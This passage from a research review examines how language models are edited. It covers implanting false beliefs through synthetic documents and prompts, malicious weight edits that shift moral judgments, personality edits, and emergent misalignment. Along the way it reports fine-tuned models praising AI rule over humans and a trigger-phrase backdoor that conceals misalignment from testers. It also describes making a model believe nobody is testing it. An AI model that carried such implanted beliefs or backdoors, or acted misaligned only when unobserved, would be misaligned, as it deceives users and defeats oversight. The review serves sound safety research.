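An edit request also comes without a source. A developer may want a model to accept any correction from the developer but to resist false claims from users, or weight changes meant to remove its safeguards. Existing tests do not distinguish these cases, although the right response differs between them. They also compare editors without holding the amount of computation equal, even though a sensible agent does not trace every consequence of new information before pursuing its other goals.

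The answers are also hard to label. If biologists discover a new species and the model learns that it is a vertebrate, the model's confidence that the species is venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much. When annotators split into two groups, their average answer represents neither. Some existing labels are doubtful even for facts that require no inference. One dataset used for editing marks "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" as true, and CounterFact treats "actor" as Tom Hanks's only profession, although a web search lists thirteen. Most tests also insert false facts, which Hase and others earlier found easier than correcting a model's mistakes.

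These objections don't undermine most multi-hop scores, because once an edit sets the first link in a chain of lookups, the rest of the chain usually has one answer. The objections matter more for looser inferences, such as whether Santos, whom an edit has made British, speaks English.

### A test against an ideal Bayesian agent

To get exact answers for looser inferences, Hase and colleagues built an artificial dataset whose rules they set themselves. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata and linked ten relations in five pairs, so that, for example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation. They then generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences covering 100,000 true facts, and deliberately made the sentences noisy, so the same person could appear with different occupations. An 83-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on this text learned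 more than 90% of the facts.

The ideal agent reads the same text and counts. If the corpus links subject *s* by relation *r* to object *o* in *n*ₒ sentences, the agent's credence in that fact is

$$p(o\mid s,r)=\frac{1+n_o}{\sum_{o'}(1+n_{o'})}$$

For a relation that depends on another, the agent averages over the possible values of the first:

$$p(o_d\mid s,r_d)=\sum_{o_u}p(o_d\mid r_d,r_u,o_u)\;p(o_u\mid s,r_u)$$

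Here *u* is the upstream relation, such as education, and *d* is the downstream relation, such as occupation. An edit counts as 1,000 new sentences or, in a second version, as the smallest number of sentences that raises the agent's credence in the new fact to at least 95%.

Suppose, for example, that the corpus says eight times that Arthur Green went to an architecture school and twice that he went to a law school, and that no other schools exist. The agent's credences in the two schools are 9/12 and 3/12. If 80% of the architecture school's alumni are architects and 5% of the law school's are, its credence that Green is an architect is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 61%. After an edit equivalent to 1,000 sentences saying he went to the law school, that credence falls to about 6%.

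Hase and colleagues generated 5,000 test cases and made the edits by fine-tuning small rank-one additions to the feed-forward blocks. The table shows how often, in percent, the transformer's answer matched the agent's.

| Edits | Stage | Edited statement | Another fact about the same subject | Same relation, other subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Before | 96 | 93 | 92 |
| All | After | 100 | 76 | 91 |
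| Those that should change the linked fact | Before | 90 | 97 | 91 |
| Those that should change the linked fact | After | 100 | 1 | 90 |

When an edit should have changed the linked fact, the transformer gave the right new answer 1% of the time. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University, which in this world makes her most likely occupation "politician" instead of "Hollywood producer". The transformer learned the new university but did not infer the new occupation. On these linked facts, the average gap between its probabilities and the agent's grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

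The 1% is weaker evidence about editing than it seems. In the second formula, Green's occupation depends only on where he studied. A sentence that states his occupation adds to the statistics for his school but does not establish a lasting fact about him. The researchers generated the corpus this way, but in the real world, someone who learned that a known architect had studied elsewhere would still think he was an architect. The transformer could also have scored 97% before editing by memorizing each person's occupation, so the scores do not show that it ever learned the link between schools and jobs.

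The transformer was incoherent even before editing. It gave badly mismatched probabilities to a sentence and to the claim that the sentence is true, and editing made the mismatch somewhat worse. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better and that other Bayesian models are possible. They present the experiment mainly as a demonstration of how to score edits against an explicit standard.

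### Writing down the world

An editor can also remove much of the ambiguity by spelling out the consequences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe each false claim in a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting evidence and some of the implications. They mention the gravity case and ask whether the year would change length or some mechanism would preserve it. The writer can answer that in a sentence, and we can then check a model's reply against the text. The invented biography of Santos, in which he is born in Lisbon and later naturalized, does the same on a small scale.

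This stipulates what should follow but does not solve the philosophical problem. Someone still chooses one of the possible worlds, and questions the text does not cover remain open. Slocum and colleagues use another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to judge whether a reply better fits the false world or the real one, and they exclude replies that could fit either.

Their question is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, which they call belief depth. They tested 24 claims in four classes:

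| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but contradicts expert knowledge |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one recent event |
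| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Donald Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | None, since the model's training data end earlier |

The main model was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and each run used one of three methods to implant a single claim. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the researchers kept the best. For AlphaEdit, they split the written description of the world into single-sentence edits.

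Synthetic document finetuning trains the model on many generated documents written as if the claim were true. A language model first proposes kinds of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then drafts ideas for each kind, writes the documents and revises them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 40,000 of these documents, about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

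The fine-tuning baselines in most editing papers use far less text, which leaves the model's output on most other prompts undetermined. A large, varied set of documents determines much more of it. An experiment by Slocum and colleagues supports this. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts produced them. More variety made little difference when they asked about the claim directly, but it greatly improved the model's use of the claim in related tasks.

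### Generality

The first part of belief depth is whether the model uses the claim without being asked about it. One claim is that the standard oven temperature for cakes is 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of bakeries' maintenance budgets, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

Prompting and document finetuning both made the model act on most claims, though they worked less well for the egregious ones, and AlphaEdit mostly failed. One claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices set by Fibonacci ratios, an invented effect called Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the prompted model and the document-trained model both built this theory into their designs. The AlphaEdit model listed Fibonacci price levels among its ordinary technical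 indicators and never mentioned the theory.

AlphaEdit probably fails partly because the method does not suit the material. It needs a short subject and a short object, but a sentence like "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" does not identify the amendment, and adding the context changes the edit key. Slocum and colleagues found that the edits often implanted one aspect of a claim but not a coherent whole, and that more rewordings of each edit did not help. Document finetuning also used more compute than AlphaEdit, and unequal compute is one of the faults Hase and colleagues list, but the extra compute improved the results in a way that more AlphaEdit rewrites did not.

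Models finetuned only on English documents also gave the implanted answer equally often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, whereas locate-then-edit changes to the bilingual Baichuan model seldom carried over between languages. The small size of the weight change does not fully explain this difference, because rank-one LoRA adapters also implanted claims strongly after ten passes through the documents, though LoRA typically adapts many matrices and ROME changes only one.

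### Robustness

The second part is whether the claim survives scrutiny. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns.

Prompted models often abandoned the false claim when challenged. One such claim was that Kansas voters passed an amendment in August 2022 removing abortion rights from the state constitution, when in fact they rejected it. When told to doubt its training, the prompted model gave the true result, but the document-trained model repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. In the debate, the document-trained model also gave legal and political reasons why so narrow a vote could have had immediate effects.

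The model's belief in egregiously false claims was weaker. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems but correctly identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Document finetuning was better at implanting claims that were more plausible to the unedited model. The probability that the unedited model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question was the best predictor of success, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests.

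Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and gave it up to 1,200 tokens to think critically before answering. The model kept giving the implanted answers at every length, and at most about one in ten reasoning traces changed sides partway through. Beyond 1,200 tokens the model only repeated itself, so the result does not extend to newer models that can reason usefully for much longer.

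When a simulated web search returned a full account of the real world, the document-trained models often switched to it. The unedited model shifted about as far toward the false account when the search returned that instead. Slocum and colleagues conclude that models simply defer to authoritative text in the prompt.

Robustness of this kind is an odd measure of rational belief. A Bayesian agent that met strong arguments against a false claim should lower its credence in the claim, but a model scores better on the debate test if it does not. The test can show that the claim is as entrenched as ordinary knowledge, but not that the model weighs evidence well.

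Document finetuning also has its own form of spillover, in which the model brings up the implanted topic where it does not belong. Without precautions, a model trained on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug in advice about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding ordinary web pages to the training data reduced this, as did starting each document with a fixed tag that the model was not trained to predict. The final models still raised the topic somewhat more often than the original model did.

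### Internal representation

The third part is whether the model represents the implanted claim the way it represents things it treats as true. Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's hidden states, on 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics. They tested it on statements of the implanted claim and of the real fact. When the claim had been implanted by prompting or document finetuning, the probe usually classified it as true and the real fact as false, except for the egregious claims.

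Prompting therefore passes this test, although its effect breaks down when the model is challenged. A probe trained on general truths can evidently respond to claims the model accepts only for the moment, so passing is weak evidence that a belief is deep.

A stricter test looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 topics they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics at a time to classify the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false claims. They missed only claims implanted by document finetuning, including all five about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

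A probe's ability to detect an implanted claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it. An analysis of one such probe found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios, which might suggest a kind of doubt. It also relied on features for how normal or expected something is. The synthetic documents use words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have learned a quirk of their writing style.

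### Training on documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every training document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A second version of the notice identified the false parts as well. With either notice, the model still adopted the claims, except for the egregious ones. Yet it easily identified such documents as untrustworthy when asked.

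They also varied how credible the documents looked, attributing claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, but this made no real difference either. An ideal agent would give a document labeled false little or no weight, so document finetuning seems to resemble learning what people say about a topic more than weighing testimony. One variant did block the claims completely. The researchers trained the model on chats whose system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model answered truthfully.

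### Implanting facts by prompt in 2026

Document finetuning needs a separate training run for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, instead tried to train a single model to treat any claim placed in a special tag in its system prompt as its own knowledge. They did this for safety testing, where an evaluator may want a model to believe, for example, that nobody is testing it.

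They generated about 10,000 false claims and up to 500 documents for each. Each training example had a claim in the tag, followed by a document written as if the claim were true. They tested the model on claims it had never seen, and counted a reply as a success only if it acted on the claim without citing the tag or the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the success rate of Qwen3 8B, the main model, rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

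On questions about causal implications and rough estimates, the method came close to ordinary document finetuning, except for events after the cutoff, where the model tended to attribute the claim to the prompt. The method was clearly weaker than ordinary document finetuning when the evaluators told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted the claim.

Sutradhar and Roger also tested the model's internal states. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a hidden state is steering the model toward, and counted how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" surfaced while the model answered. These words surfaced often when the original model was given a false claim, but in the trained model they surfaced about as rarely as for a true claim.

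The success measure is questionable because naming a source doesn't show disbelief. A person who says "I read that the amendment passed" may believe it completely, and a model that attributes a claim to its prompt is accurately reporting where the claim came from. In a later stage, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag, even in its reasoning. This raised the scores, but they warn that it may only have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag.

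Short edits are also ambiguous at test time, when the model gets one sentence with no description of the world around it. For example, one claim makes New York City the capital of Canada and places it in the Himalayas, and a test question asks for the capital's height above sea level. The model has to decide whether the rest of Canada moved too. In a published example involving a different claim, the model filled such gaps by inventing authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated.

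The study also found a side effect of ordinary document finetuning. The researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained on a single claim had lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the model trained on many claims kept most of it. Sutradhar and Roger cite two other 2026 reports, one by Peter Nutter and others and one by Axel Højmark and Jérémy Scheurer, to support the point that document finetuning can degrade a model in ways unrelated to the claim.

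### Is it belief?

Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it does. Slocum and colleagues use a similar working definition, inspired by philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, and add evidence from hidden states. Hase and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that models do more than behave as if they believe.

A language model may simulate the people who wrote its training text rather than hold views of its own. On this account, beliefs belong to whichever character the model is currently producing, and an edit does not specify whose belief it changes. The experiment with pretending fits this account, since Slocum and colleagues suggest that training altered a role-playing character and left the usual truthful one unchanged. However, training with human feedback rewards truthful and consistent answers, and some philosophers, including Thomas Hofweber,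 argue that this is enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. Nobody knows how far current training goes toward giving models such beliefs.

A model might instead be like a database, where the people who maintain it, not the database itself, are responsible for keeping it consistent. Contradictions after an edit would then be the fault of the model's maintainers.

Even a model with beliefs may not have learned how to revise them. Its training text does not change as the world does, so training never requires it to replace an old belief with a new one and adjust the rest. A few more steps of next-word prediction might make one sentence more probable without causing anything like revision. The results on labeled documents support this worry, but there is some evidence against it. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and others found that models sometimes learn more from training sources that have proved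 reliable.

The last difficulty is how strongly a model believes something. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability near 1 to a sentence that ends "I am 80% sure". An edit can change one without changing the other. The belief scores from Slocum and colleagues are the share of clear answers that support the implanted claim, so they do not measure confidence in either sense. A model that hedged nine times and asserted the claim once could score 100%.

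## Attempts to edit moral judgements and character

A value edit is a weight change meant to alter a model's moral judgments, priorities or character traits. Researchers have mostly used fact-editing tools to make these edits and tests copied from CounterFact to evaluate them. But ROME requires a subject whose key can serve as the address of the change, and a value has no obvious subject. One study used the name of an action as the subject, another used a description of a situation, and a third used the word "I". Their results look inconsistent unless one accounts for this choice.

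### An action in place of a subject

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) represents a moral statement as an action, a verb phrase and a judgment, and replaces the judgment. One edit aims to make a model complete "Stealing from a store is seen as" with "social rebellion" instead of "criminal activity". Others say that cheating on an exam illustrates creativity and that confessing to a mistake demonstrates self-incrimination. Ripa and Davies chose odd judgments deliberately, reasoning that an editor that can push a model away from a conventional judgment should also be able to make the corrections people would want.

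GPT-4 generated the actions for four ethical theories: deontology (based on rules), utilitarianism (effects on well-being), virtue ethics (character) and care ethics (relationships and needs). Each theory has 30 broad actions, such as keeping promises, and about 300 specific ones, such as keeping a promise to a friend under difficult circumstances. Every edit comes with ten rewordings of the action, ten of the verb phrase, and ten neighboring actions to which the old judgment should still apply.

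Ripa and Davies ran the experiments in 2024. They mainly used GPT-2 XL because they had a single graphics card with 40 GB of memory. The table shows the fraction of cases in which the edited model's top prediction was the new judgment, averaged over the specific actions of all four theories. SERAC and IKE, included for comparison, do not change the model's weights.

| Editor | Edited prompt | Verb phrase reworded | Action reworded |
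|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

ROME took the edit key from the last token of the action, which explains its two rewording scores. "Stealing from a store is considered" leaves that key unchanged, but "Shoplifting from a retail outlet is seen as" produces a different one. Ripa and Davies give essentially the same explanation. Four of the ten published rewordings of the theft example still end in "store" ("Filching items from a store"), and their keys may lie closer to the edited one, which could explain some of the cases in which the new judgment carried over.

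ROME did far better on the aliases in RippleEdits, but many of those were probably forms of a single name. "Stealing from a store" and "shoplifting" mean nearly the same thing, but a small model may not have represented them with nearly the same vector at the layer ROME edits.

The gap between scores on reworded verb phrases and reworded actions was smaller in a larger model. On the 30 broad actions for each theory, ROME's score on reworded actions rose from 0.30 in GPT-2 XL to 0.47 in Llama-2 7B, while its score on reworded verb phrases hardly changed (0.83 and 0.81). The gap did not narrow when MEMIT wrote 300 judgments into GPT-2 XL at once, with scores of 0.93 on the edited prompts, 0.80 on reworded verb phrases and 0.26 on reworded actions.

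Because LoRA did best, Ripa and Davies suggest that models may store moral reasoning in a more distributed way than facts. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it didn't test factual edits with matching rewordings. ROME also fails on facts when the question lacks the edited subject, as the reversed questions in BAKE showed. LoRA isn't tied to one token, so it would probably have an advantage on reworded facts as well. Fine-tuning a single layer did worst, although it was given the same moral content.

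The scores on neighboring actions look excellent. The usual locality measure was identical for every method, so Ripa and Davies replaced it with the average absolute change in a token's probability, which was 0.0004 for ROME and 0.0009 for LoRA. They rightly warn that both the measure and the prompts are limited. GPT-2 XL can continue "Evasion of taxes by concealing income is seen as" in thousands of ways, so any particular judgment probably starts with a very small probability, which could double or halve without changing the average much.

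Ripa and Davies also measured how strongly the unedited model preferred each conventional judgment, by subtracting the probability of the new judgment from that of the conventional one. The difference was clearly positive for utilitarianism, small for deontology and close to zero for care ethics and virtue ethics. GPT-2 XL therefore had little preference for the conventional judgment in the last two, and edits there mostly added a phrase rather than overturning a view. Some edits do not conflict with the old judgment at all. One replaces "protects biodiversity" with "protects tourism" as the point of funding wildlife conservation, which can do both. None of the tests involved advice or decisions, so the results don't show whether a model that calls shoplifting "social rebellion" would be more willing to recommend it.

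### One edit and many moral scenarios

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether one edit changes a model's moral answers in situations the edit never mentioned. Their benchmark, BehaviorBench, contains 1,001 scenarios drawn from existing collections and sorted into three tiers: everyday social norms, fairly clear moral judgments, and dilemmas in which the right action is disputed.

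Huang and colleagues made two kinds of edit. One changes what the model would do in a situation. For example, a student discussing a finished group project can either credit his teammates or exaggerate his own part. The other changes the model's verdict on an action described in the prompt. Edits of either kind can be what they call benevolent or malicious. They edited the model's weights with ROME and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that uses a mask to limit the damage, and used MEMIT and LoRA in additional experiments. They compared these methods with ICE, which only states the desired behavior in the prompt.

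ROME and FT-M were highly effective on the edited scenarios, in both directions and on several open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues then measured how a single edit changed moral accuracy, the share of answers that match the source datasets' labels, on other scenarios. They report extensive shifts after weight edits and smaller ones after ICE. The paper gives the size of these shifts only in charts, with error bars over five repetitions.

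Among the types of moral question, answers about justice and virtue changed most, and answers about duties, which the benchmark labels deontology, changed least. These differences may reflect the questions as much as the values, since each subset has its own format and starting accuracy.

The edits barely changed general abilities. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five edits. BoolQ and NaturalQuestions test general knowledge, GSM8K tests grade-school math, and NLI tests whether the model can tell if one statement follows from another.

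| Edit | BoolQ | NaturalQuestions | GSM8K | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 33.0 | 99.6 | 85.2 |
| ROME, malicious | 61.8 | 33.5 | 99.6 | 84.6 |
| ROME, benevolent | 61.0 | 33.1 | 99.4 | 84.5 |
| FT-M, malicious | 61.2 | 33.2 | 99.6 | 85.1 |
| FT-M, benevolent | 61.4 | 32.7 | 99.6 | 85.1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could shift a model's morals without users noticing. The GSM8K score of 99.6% is hard to accept because it is far above what 8-billion-parameter models normally reach, and the prompt told the model to answer in numerals and give no additional context. A measure on which such a model scores almost perfectly may be too lenient to reveal damage. The other three columns are more believable, and all indicate that one edit does little to unrelated knowledge, as is true of most single factual edits.

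The project page for *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* describes a similar result for prejudice from *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. After one ROME edit inserted a biased sentence about gender into Llama 3 8B, the model's bias scores rose for gender and for most other categories, including race, religion and sexual orientation. ROME and fine-tuning raised general bias much more than a prompt did.

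### A change of morals or a change of answer

Many of these tests are multiple-choice. In the group-project scenario, for example, the model must choose between two actions by answering A or B. A single edit that teaches the model to write "B" in one scenario might make it write "B" more often everywhere, which would change its moral accuracy score without changing its morals.

Huang and colleagues balanced the labels, which partly rules out the possibility that an edited model is just repeating one letter. If "A" is right in half the cases, a model that always writes "A" scores about 50%. A fall from 90% to 10% would therefore have to mean that the model was picking the wrong actions, but a fall from 90% to about 50% is what repeating one letter would produce. Repeating one letter can't produce a rise after a benevolent edit, but a rise could occur if the edit teaches the model to give a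 bare "A" or "B" where it used to hedge or refuse.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the two-option scenarios as open questions, such as "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?", which removes the option letters. But they seem to have used the open questions mainly to test an edit on the scenario it targeted and to test closed commercial models, which they could change only through the prompt. The charts of wider shifts after weight edits appear to use the fixed options.

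The general ability tests give limited evidence about whether the edits biased the models toward particular answers. BoolQ and NLI require "True" or "False", and the edited models still answered them about as well as before, so the edits had not made the models always choose one of those words. These tests would not detect a new preference for the letter B or for the verdict "wrong".

The design therefore does not rule out a shift in answer format. Swapping the order of the options or reporting accuracy separately for each letter would test for it. A better control, which Huang and colleagues do not report, would use the same editor to make the same letter the answer to a question with no moral content, then measure moral accuracy.

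Some labels in the hardest tier are also disputable. In one scenario, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The dataset labels refusal as the good action and euthanasia as the bad one. Many people would disagree, so a lower score on such scenarios means that the model agrees less often with the labels, not necessarily that it behaves worse.

Cohen and colleagues found that in-context editing (ICE), which puts the false fact in the prompt, often reached the fact's implications better than a ROME edit did. For moral edits, prompts worked less well than weight edits, especially when the goal was malicious behavior. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training, which makes models resist instructions to behave badly; a weight edit contains no such instruction.

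### Why both results can be true

In CounterMoral, an edited judgment of an action usually did not carry over when the action was described with a synonym. In BehaviorBench, one edit seemed to affect situations that had nothing obvious in common with it. This may be partly because the two benchmarks differ greatly in how large a change must be before they detect it.

The overlap formula for rank-one edits shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit raises the score of its target answer (the raw number the model converts into a probability) by 6 at the edit key. If another prompt produces a key with an overlap of 0.3, and the later layers pass the change on in proportion, the target gains 1.8 on that prompt. In a two-way choice, a model that preferred the right option by 1 now prefers the wrong one, and the probability of the right option drops from 73% to 31%.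 But a phrase like "social rebellion" might start 8 points below the model's favorite continuation, and a gain of 1.8 leaves it far behind. The same weak spread could therefore flip many two-way choices and still fail nearly every test that requires an unusual phrase.

The choice of subject probably matters too. Huang and colleagues treat the whole scenario as the subject when they edit behavior. If ROME takes its key from the scenario's last token, that token will often be a period or a common word, and other scenarios written to the same template may produce similar keys. CounterMoral's actions are shorter and more specific. The models also differ, since BehaviorBench used chat models trained to answer questions, while most of CounterMoral used a small model that only continues text.

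On this account, the shift on BehaviorBench is closer to spillover than to inference from a new principle. A model that had learned a principle should change its answers only where the principle applies, and a broad moral accuracy score cannot distinguish this pattern from a general push toward one kind of answer.

### Personality on a single topic

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, tried to edit character by changing a model's opinions. Their benchmark, PersonalityEdit, covers 2,000 topics and three traits from the Big Five, a standard psychological model of personality: extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions. Each edit pairs a topic with a trait. For example, after an edit toward neuroticism on the topic of Coldplay, the model might say that the hype around the band makes it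 feel overwhelmed. GPT-4 wrote the sample opinions, and people checked some of them.

Mao and colleagues want this trait to appear only on the edited topic, and they count any change in the model's opinions on other topics as damage, which they call drawdown. After an edit about Coldplay, for example, the model should sound anxious about Coldplay and the same as before about everything else. The benchmark therefore treats a character trait like a fact about a single subject, and doesn't test whether the model has become anxious in general.

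The table shows the percentage of the model's new opinions in which a trained classifier recognized the intended trait, along with the drawdown score, where lower is better. Of these methods, only MEND changes the weights.

| Method | GPT-J, trait recognized | GPT-J, drawdown | Llama-2 7B Chat, trait recognized | Llama-2 7B Chat, drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 35.5 | 1.1 | 29.8 | 0.8 |
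| Prompt | 34.5 | 12.2 | 68.5 | 23.8 |
| IKE | 39.3 | 2.7 | 72.0 | 14.1 |

With three traits and evenly divided targets, a classifier guessing at random would be right about a third of the time. MEND's edits are therefore hardly distinguishable from no edit. The figures also overstate its performance, because MEND often left the models unable to write fluently, and Mao and colleagues removed the incoherent replies before scoring.

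MEND did better when edit success was measured by the likelihood of prewritten opinions instead of by the model's own text. On GPT-J, it scored 55.5, compared with 47.4 for IKE and 38.4 for the prompt. Scoring prewritten text overstated the success of personality edits, just as teacher forcing did for factual edits. MEND's low drawdown is also weak evidence of precision, because an edit that changes almost nothing is unlikely to have side effects.

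### Rank-one edits to the word "I"

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, instead wanted a trait that appears in every conversation. They turned items from the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people along four pairs of opposites such as thinking and feeling, into edits. One prompt asks whether emotionally resonating things or factual arguments persuade the model more, then starts the answer with "I usually feel more persuaded by". The edit makes the next word "factual". They used a variant of ROME to apply 12 such edits for each trait, with "I" or "me" as the subject.

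Hwang and colleagues then gave the edited models opening lines from a collection of emotional conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply expressed the target trait. These lines are very different from the questionnaire, so the test measures transfer. For four traits, the table shows the proportion of replies that expressed the target trait, from 0 to 1.

| Trait | Qwen2.5 1.5B, unedited | Edited | Prompted | Mistral 7B, unedited | Edited | Prompted |
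|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0.365 | 0.620 | 0.305 | 0.381 | 0.444 | 0.585 |
| Feeling | 0.635 | 0.726 | 0.723 | 0.619 | 0.664 | 0.786 |
| Introversion | 0.560 | 0.636 | 0.560 | 0.524 | 0.585 | 0.589 |
| Extraversion | 0.410 | 0.524 | 0.716 | 0.476 | 0.485 | 0.699 |

Across all eight traits, the edits raised the rate by an average of about 0.12 in Qwen and 0.05 in Mistral. The only large gain was for thinking in the small Qwen model. On Mistral, a simple prompt beat the edits on every trait, and combining the two did slightly better than either alone. On Qwen, the 12 edits came close to fine-tuning on 10,000 to 23,000 labeled examples for some traits and beat it for thinking, sensing and judging. Edits aimed at the Big Five also worked when they went against the models' usual manner. In Qwen, they cut expressed agreeableness from 0.826 to 0.651 and raised neuroticism from 0.230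 to 0.390.

The choice of "I" probably explains why these edits spread when CounterMoral's did not, since "I" appears in most conversations and hardly any prompt contains "stealing from a store". In the published example, the user says "I had a good day at work", and the thinking-edited model replies with a remark about the user's interesting perspective and a question about television, without using "I". The edited matrix may have responded to the user's "I", because nothing in a rank-one edit identifies who is speaking. Hwang and colleagues describe the method as changing the model's self-representation, but they don't test whether it changes how the model describes other people.

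MEMIT produced smaller gains than ROME. Making 16 edits worked slightly worse than making 12 on all four traits where Hwang and colleagues varied the number. Most edits didn't affect the fluency of replies, but those toward perceiving, the open and spontaneous pole of a Myers-Briggs pair, lowered naturalness from 4.08 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. Hwang and colleagues say that Mistral has the same weakness, but the appendix table for Mistral repeats the Qwen figures exactly, so one of the two tables is probably a mistake.

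They also claim that the edited personality resists prompts that ask for the opposite trait. Their robustness score is

$$R = \frac{1}{|p - 0.5|}$$

where *p* is the rate at which the model expresses a trait under the opposing prompt. The score rewards a rate near one half, not loyalty to the edited trait. A model that kept its edited trait 90% of the time under pressure would score 2.5, while a model that kept it 60% of the time would score 10. A high score therefore shows that the opposing prompt didn't fully take over, which is less than a stable character.

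### Narrow training with broad effects

These edits were meant to change a judgment or a trait, but researchers have also changed a model's values by accident, using training data that contain no statements about values. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't warn the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the replies were misaligned, for example praising the idea of AI ruling over humans or giving harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such replies. The rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions fixed in advance. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, fine-tuned the same way, gave misaligned replies to the eight selected questions about 5%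 of the time.

The controls make this result much easier to interpret than the shift in BehaviorBench. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned one model on secure code for the same requests, and it stayed aligned. Another model also stayed aligned after training on the same flawed code, but with users asking for it for a computer security class. The code alone therefore does not cause the change, and the difference is the apparent intention behind it. A third control, trained to comply with harmful requests, behaved differently from the insecure-code model, which often still refused harmful requests but gave malicious answers to harmless questions.

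They also showed that a broad change can remain hidden. A model trained on flawed code after a trigger phrase and good code otherwise gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost never without it. Someone who tested that model only on questions without the phrase would conclude that its values were intact.

Models trained on 6,000 different examples became much more misaligned than models trained on 500 examples repeated more often. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that more varied documents made an implanted claim more useful in related tasks. The models gave more misaligned answers when a prompt asked for replies in a code-like format, closer to the training data, but they also gave misaligned answers without it. A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misalignment rates of up to about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, so the more capable model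 was no safer.

### A single rank-one adapter

The mechanism is hard to study in open models trained on flawed code, because their replies are often incoherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues instead trained models on text giving bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for dangerous sports. Up to 40% of replies were misaligned, while about 99% were coherent. Misalignment occurred in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including some with only half a billion parameters.

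They could also produce it with one rank-one LoRA adapter in one layer of Qwen2.5 14B. The adapter adds to a weight matrix the product of a column vector *b* and a row vector *a*, so for any incoming key *q* the output changes by

$$\Delta q = b\,(a\cdot q)$$

This has the same algebraic form as a ROME edit, but here training sets both vectors to lower the loss on thousands of examples, and the row vector is not tied to the key of one subject. A rank-one change can therefore be narrow or broad, depending on which keys its row vector responds to.

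In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues used nine such adapters and found that six contributed to general misalignment and two specifically to bad medical advice. Models trained on different kinds of harmful advice also developed similar internal directions for misalignment. Removing the direction found in one model suppressed misaligned replies in the others, which suggests that the different datasets had strengthened something the base model already represented.

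### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

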